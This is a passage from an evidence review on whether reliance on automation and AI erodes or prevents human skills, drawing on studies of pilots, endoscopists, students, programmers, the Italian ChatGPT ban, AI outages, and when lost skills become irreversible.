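The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand. During arrival, they did not make significantly more errors by hand than with the autopilot. They struggled more after abandoning a landing, when a lot happens quickly, and in one of the two hand-flown conditions they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

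The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the flight. All but one could tune a radio beacon and reach it, so they had not forgotten how to use the older navigation equipment. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. When the alerting system was secretly disabled, they almost always noticed that an instrument was behaving oddly but often failed to follow it up. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, which signals that the wings are about to lose lift, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

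Casner's pilots may have done better on physical skills than on mental ones partly because they had practised the physical skills more. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on to keep in practice, while none practised navigating by radio beacon. Recent practice can't be the whole explanation, because only two at least sometimes turned the flight director off as well, and the group still did reasonably well without it. Physical skills may also last longer than mental ones, which would agree with a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues that retested pilots after four months without flying. But Casner's study had no earlier scores for its pilots, and some may never have been very good at diagnosing faults.

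Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots could preserve their navigation skills by following what the computer was doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. This supports the idea that actively supervising a tool helps maintain a skill, but less skilled pilots, or those who found the simulator tiring, may have been more likely to let their minds wander. People who read AI drafts line by line may also keep their skills better than those who skim them, but a study of 16 pilots is too small to establish that.

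Other researchers have found a greater decline in hand-flying skill than Casner did. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

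An earlier study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains, who had personally made an average of 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers went outside the limits for keeping a licence. The captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole gap. *Flying the Needles* partly addresses this by including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets.

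These findings conflict with Casner's less than they first appear to. Casner counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and colleagues used a stricter limit and also measured small deviations. Casner's pilots were volunteers, who may be better or more confident than average, while the airline in the earlier Haslbeck study scheduled nearly all of its pilots to take part. Even in that study, 48 of the 57 pilots stayed within the limits. Together, the results suggest that experienced pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise, and that a minority become bad enough to fail a test.

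Pilots may not notice their own loss of skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they performed below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate on every manoeuvre. Like the drivers' ratings of their sense of direction, this result is a reason not to rely on asking people whether they could manage without a tool.

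### What survived, and whether the rest came back

In these cases, people mostly kept the parts of a skill they continued to use. Chinese typists can read characters they can't write, and pupils who used calculators but still had arithmetic lessons mostly learned to calculate on paper. Pilots kept their skill at controlling the aircraft better than their skill at navigating, which a computer had been doing for them. Navigation on the ground fits the pattern only loosely, because nobody has shown convincingly that GPS causes a lasting decline. Pilots' instrument scanning is a partial exception, since it held up with little practice, perhaps because they had learned it so thoroughly.

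If AI follows the same pattern, a lawyer who edits AI drafts should get worse at deciding how to structure a contract from scratch sooner than at spotting a badly worded clause. Testing only the work that people still do when they use AI would then miss the skills most likely to be fading.

These studies are much less useful for judging whether a loss is reversible, because the researchers rarely measured recovery. The experiment that required Dutch pupils to write down their working came closest, but it tested an immediate change of method, not relearning after years of disuse. Dahmani and Bohbot retested their drivers after three years but did not ask any of them to stop using GPS for a month. Casner and colleagues had each pilot for about five hours, which might have been long enough to have pilots repeat a failed approach and see whether they improved.

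## What studies of AI show in medicine, schoolwork, writing and coding

Researchers have begun testing what people can do without AI after using it to examine patients, study, write or program. In most of these studies, people were learning something new with AI's help, so the results are evidence about never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place. The main evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where researchers checked whether experienced doctors' skills had declined.

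### Medicine

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. AI systems analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

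Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies and that AI was available to them on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the margin of error for that fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

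The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time. Sánchez lists trends over time, the season and the mix of patients as possible explanations. The mix of patients could matter a lot, because if the centres tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer, and the unaided detection rate would have dropped even if the doctors were as good as ever.

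The closest test of the Polish result is a Norwegian trial, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more across 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced endoscopists did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced ones went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it.

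That last figure may not reflect a lasting gain, because the doctors who found the most polyps also did most of the colonoscopies in the final phase. Once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher than before AI, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In the Norwegian trial, the odds for experienced doctors were 7% lower after AI than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds were 31% lower after adjustment for other factors, with a margin from 47% lower to 11% lower. These ranges overlap, and both results are consistent with AI lowering the odds by 15% or 20%. The Norwegian trial found no deskilling among experienced doctors, but it can't rule out a drop from about 28% to 23%.

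The trials also differed in ways that could explain the gap between their results. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps under 5 mm, and Sánchez describes a randomised trial by an Italian-led team which found that AI mostly helps doctors find small adenomas. Doctors who relied on AI to find tiny growths could therefore have got worse at spotting them without affecting the Norwegian figures. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it much.

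Even if AI did cause the fall in Poland, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They were still performing colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. Pedersen and colleagues point to an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Doctors who had learned to wait for the AI's box might keep waiting when the AI was off. Patients would be harmed either way, but a doctor could probably correct a habit of attention faster than relearn a skill.

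Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI after AI came into use, according to a summary by Pedersen and colleagues. But the study ran for three years, and doctors may improve with experience over that time, which could hide a loss.

Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Over the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did without AI after training, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend about a minute longer looking, though 38% of procedures had no recorded time. Orzeszko and colleagues think that the AI's frequent alerts during training taught these doctors to examine the bowel more carefully.

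This is the opposite of never-skilling, and it is plausible for a tool that points at something the trainee can check immediately. But the study didn't assign the six doctors at random, and trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36% in earlier research, so one unusually good doctor could account for much of the difference. Having 6,000 patients doesn't solve this problem, because the study effectively compares three doctors with three others.

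AI can also mislead doctors while they are using it, which is different from deskilling. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists, whose skill was the same throughout, rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

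### Schoolwork

Pupils are still learning basic skills, so experiments in schools can test whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill in the first place (never-skilling). Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran one with nearly a thousand pupils in high school maths classes (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Some pupils practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, some used GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards to protect learning, and a comparison group had no AI. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the comparison group, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch" during practice.

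Some AI help improves learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those with ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, and those with no help by 1.85%. This comparison is more favourable to AI than the one in the school experiment, because people without help had nobody to explain the problems when they got stuck.

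Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly assigned 120 Brazilian business students to prepare a short presentation about AI with either ChatGPT or books, articles and ordinary web searches. In a surprise retention test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the other group.

The ChatGPT group also studied less, averaging 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Part of the harm may therefore come from shorter study time, and a teacher could reduce that part by getting students to study for longer.

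Several features of the experiment make the result less certain. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so it is unclear how many questions covered material a student had worked on. Barcaui suggests that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but there was no test just after the presentations, so that group may instead have learned less to begin with.

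*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had a chatbot that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had been given the chatbot solved 57% of these, and the others solved 74%.

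Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants probably stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed this by screening everyone with an unaided test at the start. The gap fell to six percentage points, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the group without it. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

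The researchers also counted how often people skipped a problem, which they took as a sign of giving up. People who had used AI skipped more often in the first experiment (20% against 11%) and in the reading experiment (8% against 1%). In the second experiment the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nobody lost money for skipping or for wrong answers, so people might persist more when the result matters to them.

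These adults could already do basic fractions and can't have lost the skill in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practised on a series of harder problems, while many in the AI group had not. Some of the AI group may also have resented doing by hand what the chatbot had been doing for them. Skipping problems for that reason would be a mild form of dependence.

Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group, which had no AI. People who had access to the chatbot but ignored it solved 89%, far more than the comparison group, even though both groups had worked alone. The most likely reason is that people who ignored the chatbot were better at fractions or more motivated. The same could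 be true of people who asked for hints, so their higher scores don't show that asking for hints protects learning.

### Writing

The best-known study of writing, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), used a 32-electrode headset to measure the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays on topics from the SAT, an American university entrance test. One group used ChatGPT, another web search without AI, and a third no tools. *Your brain and ChatGPT*, a news article about the study, reports its conclusion that AI reduces effort in the moment but builds up a "cognitive debt", a lack of critical engagement that affects memory and creativity.

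Brain activity during a task is a poor guide to skill. Someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay will do less mental work on it, however well they can write. Showing deskilling would require evidence that people later wrote worse essays on their own than they had before using ChatGPT.

The study's fourth session came closest to this. Eighteen participants returned and swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote alone and vice versa. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who had written without tools all along. But they were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had done so three times, and unfamiliarity could account for some of the difference. The study also had no unaided essays from them at the start for comparison. Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by a small sample, and the problem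 is worst in this session, which split 18 people between the two directions of the swap.

Other experiments suggest that people gain little lasting skill from writing with AI, which is less serious than losing skill they already had. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) summarises an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the logic-puzzle study. People produced better work with AI on tasks such as writing a performance review or a welcoming email, but the improvement vanished when they did the next task alone. Wiles and colleagues found much the same with consultants who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". In another study, however, call-centre staff kept some of their gains during outages.

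### Coding

Shen and Tamkin's own experiment shows that experienced people can also fail to learn. They asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as running a timer while it waits for data. All the programmers could search the web, and half also had an AI chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding how the library works.

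Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. People using AI took about 23 minutes and those without it about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

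The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Programmers working without AI had run into a median of three errors, which they had to fix, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people how the library worked. That would be a problem for people who check AI-written code, because using AI would give them fewer errors from which to learn to recognise mistakes.

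The researchers also watched screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
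| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who tried to understand the code scored about as well as programmers without AI, or better. Whether people pasted the AI's code or typed it out made no noticeable difference. The groups that scored 39% and 86% had both let the AI write the code. These groups were tiny, though, and people chose their own approach, so the scores may partly reflect that good programmers ask better questions and also do better on quizzes.

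AI users had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than people without AI did, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. The airline pilots who overrated their unaided flying had been away from it for much longer, so people may notice that they haven't learned something more easily than that a skill is fading.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to keep people from using AI on an unaided test. In an early pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. Stricter warnings in another pilot reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then recruited from a different platform and checked screen recordings. If an employer sends staff an unsupervised test and asks them not to use AI, some of the scores will probably be too high.

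The chatbot in the experiment ran on GPT-4o, which is far less capable than the agents programmers use in late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because agents leave people even less to do, but the experiment did not test this. The participants also had no particular reason to learn Trio, and someone who needed it for their job might have tried harder.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and looks for signs of AI use in their practice records. Among most users, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users on the rosters of two elite contests, the ICPC for university students and the IOI for school pupils. Among ICPC contestants who had started in the AI era, those whose habits had shifted further towards AI tended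 to perform better when working without it.

The paper's explanation is that contests that ban AI filter out people who let it replace their practice, leaving those who used it and still learned. If so, an employer who hires only people who pass a hard unaided exam could wrongly conclude that AI does no harm, because the exam has already screened out the people AI harmed. The study can't establish causation because people chose whether to use AI. Slower improvement is also not the same as a decline, and neither coding study tested whether established programmers became worse at something they used to do well.

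### How long the effects last

Most of these studies tested people very soon after they had used AI. The table below gives the timing where it is clear.

| People tested | What the test could reveal | When they worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | Deskilling | On some days during their first three months with AI |
| Experienced Norwegian endoscopists | Deskilling | After AI was gone, about four months later on average than their work with it |
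| Endoscopists who trained with AI | Never-skilling | During their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training |
| Brazilian students | Never-skilling | 45 days after studying |
| Adults doing fractions or reading | Missed practice and giving up | Immediately |
| Programmers learning Trio | Never-skilling | Immediately |

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues also tested people within the same session. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they found might be gone hours later. They also warn that such effects could build up over years of daily use and be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices, but a 15-minute experiment can't show whether that happens.

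No study measured a loss and then followed the same people until they recovered. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling in colonoscopy may disappear after doctors stop using AI, which would explain why they found no deskilling and Budzyń and colleagues did. But they did not test doctors without AI during the months when the doctors were using it, so they could not tell whether the doctors got worse and then recovered or never got worse.

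The Norwegian figures could also miss a short-lived loss. Each experienced doctor did between 47 and 260 colonoscopies in the final phase, and the researchers averaged over all of them. A doctor who missed polyps in the first ten patients and was back to normal by the twentieth would hardly have affected the result. A better test would include some AI-free days while doctors are using AI, then withdraw AI completely and plot polyp detection from the first patient onwards, so that researchers could estimate recovery time.

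Participants in the learning experiments might have been able to catch up quickly. Barcaui's ChatGPT users saved 2.6 hours of study, and if another hour or two would have closed the gap, they lost little by using it. The programmers could perhaps have learned Trio properly in an afternoon. Someone who has skipped the learning with every new tool for five years would have much more to make up, and may lack the basic knowledge that makes the next tool easy to learn. None of the experiments lasted long enough to measure this longer-term effect.

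## What happens when AI is taken away

The most direct way to find out whether someone depends on AI is to take it away. Researchers have done this, an Italian regulator did it nationwide, and frequent outages of AI services provide smaller tests.

Output usually falls when a useful tool disappears, and the fall alone doesn't show that anyone has lost skill. The insurance assessor in the earlier example settled 35 claims a day with AI and 14 on the day it failed. She had settled 20 a day before the system arrived, so losing the AI's help explains 15 of the 21 missing claims, and only the other six point to lost capability. A manager without that old figure would see a fall of 60% and might blame all of it on deskilling.

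### Unable, slower or unwilling

A drop in output can also have different causes. Some people can't do the task to an acceptable standard however long they take. Others do it well but slowly, and others could do it but would rather not, so they postpone it, skip it or hand in worse work. An employer could tell these apart by giving people plenty of time and a good reason to try. This matters because inability may take months of training to fix, while extra staff can make up for slowness and better incentives may overcome reluctance.

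In the fraction and reading experiments by Liu and colleagues, everyone did the final problems alone. The problems people didn't solve fall roughly into those they skipped and those they tried but got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Tried but wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | Had used AI | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| | No AI | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | Had used AI | 71% | 19% | 10% |
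| | No AI | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| Reading | Had used AI | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| | No AI | 89% | 10% | 1% |

In each experiment, skipping accounts for about half of the gap between the groups. Some people may have skipped problems because they expected to fail, so that half may not all be due to unwillingness.

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. In their view, people who have watched a chatbot finish in seconds find the same work more tiring to do themselves, even if they are as good at it as before. The experiments did not test this explanation, but programmers have described something similar.

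### Programmers who would rather not

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this reluctance while trying to measure how AI affects developers' speed. In early 2025, it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second study with newer tools. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI.

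In February 2026 METR reported that the new results were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason.

When METR tried to repeat its study, it collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of them had been in the first study, which had 16 developers according to Fortune, so most of the original group came back. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) therefore overstated the problem when it reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part. METR thinks refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks, although the missing developers probably include some of the most active AI users.

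METR's main explanation is that developers now expected AI to save them more time. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it says probably contributed. Both explanations concern developers' willingness to work without AI rather than their ability, since the developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks seems to have expected to be able to finish them.

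Lost skill could also have played a part, because a programmer who is out of practice has more to gain from AI. METR's ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, with a margin from 38% less to 9% more. This estimate only compares the two ways of working, so the change from the first study could reflect better AI, developers having become slower without AI, or both. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, which could mean inability or just a lack of interest.

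Still, METR's explanation is more likely. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and AI coding agents had spread among them only during 2025, which left little time to forget how to program. METR says it may pay more in future experiments. If it offered different rates to different developers, it could estimate how much extra they want for working without AI. Someone who refuses at $50 an hour but accepts at $150 can work without AI but prefers not to.

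### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which frequent users of language models in South Korea were asked to work without them for four consecutive working days. Ten people, six of them students, completed the study. They wrote at least five diary entries a day, each when they wanted to use a model, and gave an interview afterwards.

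Much of what participants described was slowness or reluctance. They found ordinary web searches laborious and underestimated how long tasks would take. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided the emails didn't have to be perfect. She also put tasks off until the study was over. Her output over those four days would have been a poor measure of her ability.

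Two participants came closer to describing inability. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code to and from the model without fully understanding it. An undergraduate had never done a coding task without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and had little wish to learn. She would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Her case looks like never-skilling combined with unwillingness. Nobody tested whether either participant's self-assessment was accurate.

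All ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. Oh and colleagues nevertheless argue that the difficulties are signs that people had reorganised their work around a tool they expected to be there, rather than skill degradation. That explains the slow web searches reasonably well, but it is less convincing for the developer who couldn't find bugs. The study can't show how common such problems are, because the researchers chose people who used language models heavily and depended on them.

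During the four days, participants understood their own work better and felt more ownership of it. Some found a colleague more helpful than the model. They had been reluctant to ask colleagues for fear of being a burden.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. Researchers used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries.

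Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, programmers there who listed an employer or other organisation published about half as many software releases as expected. Their output then returned to normal. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had spent those two days finding ways round the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), their revised paper, replaced that analysis with one of more than 36,000 GitHub users over the four working days before and the four after the ban began, and found no significant change in overall output. Experienced users resolved fewer bug reports and requests, but less experienced users became more likely to produce something, perhaps because ChatGPT had been distracting them or giving them faulty code.

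A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. It followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the quarter of users with the newest accounts it fell by 15.2%, while the rest showed no significant change. *Beyond Code* also reports that these beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. But their output by then was not significantly different from its pre-ban level, so this is weak evidence of lasting disruption.

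Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of about 8% in the first week, so the difference in the two studies' lengths doesn't explain why their results disagree. The studies also used different comparison countries and different measures of output, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

Some programmers may never have lost access to AI. Interest in VPNs, which can disguise a user's location, jumped after the ban, and GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls for programming languages that Copilot supported and those it didn't, which suggests that few people switched to Copilot.

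Even a perfectly enforced ban would have revealed little about deskilling, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and programmers had hardly had time to lose skills built up over years. The 6.4% fall is better understood as a measure of how much ChatGPT had been helping them. Italian output was down about 8% in the first week, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth, so it did not recover steadily as people got used to working alone.

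The ban seems to have also affected other office work. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. A count of forecasts can't show whether the Italians were unable to write more, needed longer for each one or chose to wait.

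### Outages

Short interruptions to AI services have become common. The internet-measurement company Ookla counted the days when American users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot. Counting each service separately, it found 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Part of the rise may come from having more users to report problems.

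People can often wait out a short outage. *AIDA* (2026) compares a register of AI outages with records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. During hours when OpenAI's services were down, releases of new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already running traded as usual. After outages of coding assistants, programmers released the interrupted work on the third day. They had postponed it, so the drop in releases doesn't show that they couldn't do the work without AI.

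Stock traders may also wait for AI to return. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that private investors made 6.3% fewer trades while ChatGPT was down. In a study described by Singapore Management University, total trading volume did not fall until about half an hour into an outage, and it fell more for companies that had just released news. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news, not to place orders. They may be able to read a company announcement unaided but prefer to wait for the chatbot.

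People who lose access to one model can also switch to another. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed 302 developers through a suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They submitted an average of 4.8 sets of code changes a day before the model's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned. But 84 of them submitted work during the suspension that still credited Claude. Because developers could still use other models, their steady output doesn't show that they could manage without AI.

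Users can't switch to another AI service if every service goes down together. Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian news report, describes a September afternoon when those four services were practically unavailable for a few hours and remarks that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. This is only mildly reassuring, because most office work can wait for an afternoon.

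### Call-centre staff who kept their gains

*When the Scaffold Stays On* points out that most studies of AI and productivity measure what people produce while they have the tool. It mentions a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond as an exception. Staff there answered technical questions from small businesses by online chat, and an AI system suggested replies that they could use, change or ignore. The system occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours.

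The researchers compared the length of chats during these failures with those from before staff had ever used the AI, a comparison the Italian studies could not usefully make. Staff who lost the AI after a month of using it were not much faster than before they got it. After three months with the AI, they handled chats faster than before they got it, even when it was down. The improvement appeared among staff who had followed many of the suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them.

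The staff probably learned because they could see straight away how a customer reacted to a suggested reply, much as trainee endoscopists could immediately check what the AI had marked. They also kept practising, because they followed fewer than four in ten suggestions on average and remained responsible for every message.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Chats during outages were an estimated 15% to 25% shorter than before the AI arrived, a bigger improvement than when the system was working. Outages may have coincided with easier chats, or the estimates may be imprecise. Either is more likely than staff doing better without the AI than with it. Some staff also kept receiving suggestions during outages. The researchers measured only how long these chats took, so staff may have been quicker but solved fewer problems.

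### How long a withdrawal has to last

An outage of a few hours tests whether an organisation can cope with a short interruption better than it tests what its staff can do without AI, because postponing the work is often the sensible choice. A planned drill can prevent this by requiring people to finish the work, but a drill lasting a day or two mostly measures their first attempts. It can't show whether they would recover their skills over the following months.

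Over several months without AI, some people would relearn the task and others might find new ways to do it. One of the Korean participants thought that after a year without language models, people would discuss their work with each other more. Oh and colleagues suggest that a study lasting more than a month might produce different findings. Withdrawals that long are rare, though one occurred at an accounting firm that dropped its software.

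Even a long period without AI can be hard to interpret. If the insurance assessor were still settling only 14 claims a day after three months without her system, she might have lost the skill. But the rules might also have changed since she last worked alone, and the colleagues who used to answer her questions might have left.

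## When a loss becomes irreversible, and when that matters

The same loss of skill can be temporary for one organisation and effectively permanent for another. If the insurance assessor settles only 14 claims a day for three months, the delay is a nuisance for customers who can wait for their money but a disaster for those who need it to pay for an operation.

### Strict and practical irreversibility

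A loss is strictly irreversible if no amount of time or money could restore the skill. Clear cases are hard to find. A surgeon may lose the steady hands the work requires, but the profession can train another. Even if the last person with a skill dies and leaves no records, others might work it out again, as somebody once did, though they might not recover all of it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental decisions, points out that a replanted forest can look much like the original and still differ from it ecologically. A revived craft could likewise produce good work but lack techniques that nobody wrote down.

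A loss is practically irreversible if recovery takes longer than the work can be interrupted, or costs more than anyone will pay. A team that would need two years to relearn how to work acceptably without AI can recover in time if its job is to revise a building code that can wait three years. But if the same team runs payroll, which can wait perhaps a week, the loss is practically irreversible, even though its members are just as able to relearn the work.

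Some organisations already work out how long they can tolerate a disruption. Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, requires firms to set a limit on disruption for each important service. Under its *Impact tolerances*, firms must include a length of time in the limit and set it at the point where further disruption would put their safety and soundness at risk. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary uses a similar term, "maximum tolerable period of disruption". To judge whether a loss of skill is reversible, a bank would have to compare its disruption limit with the time its staff would need to be able to provide the service without AI.

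The comparison assumes that the AI fails today. If it keeps working, the payroll team can spend the next two years retraining and may regain the skill before anyone needs it. Until then, the company is exposed to any failure that lasts more than a week. It can also prepare for a longer outage, for example by arranging to repeat last month's wages and correct them later. A hospital that has kept four radiologists in practice can tolerate a much longer interruption than a hospital with none, because those four can cover urgent scans while the others relearn.

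### Too little time, or nobody to teach

People who once had a skill can relearn it much faster than they first learned it and still need months of practice. That is too slow if the work that depends on the skill can stop for only a month. Retraining more people at once wouldn't help much, because each of them would need that practice.

Managers may overlook this delay. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that organisations often expect human ability to return once they remove an AI system, but they may be short of skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own judgement. The argument is plausible, but the paper's two cases don't test it. Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool because it was biased against women, and Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows how three years of using it affected recruiters' judgement. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused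 about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Investigators documented debts, broken families and slow compensation, but those findings don't show whether officials had become worse at assessing claims themselves.

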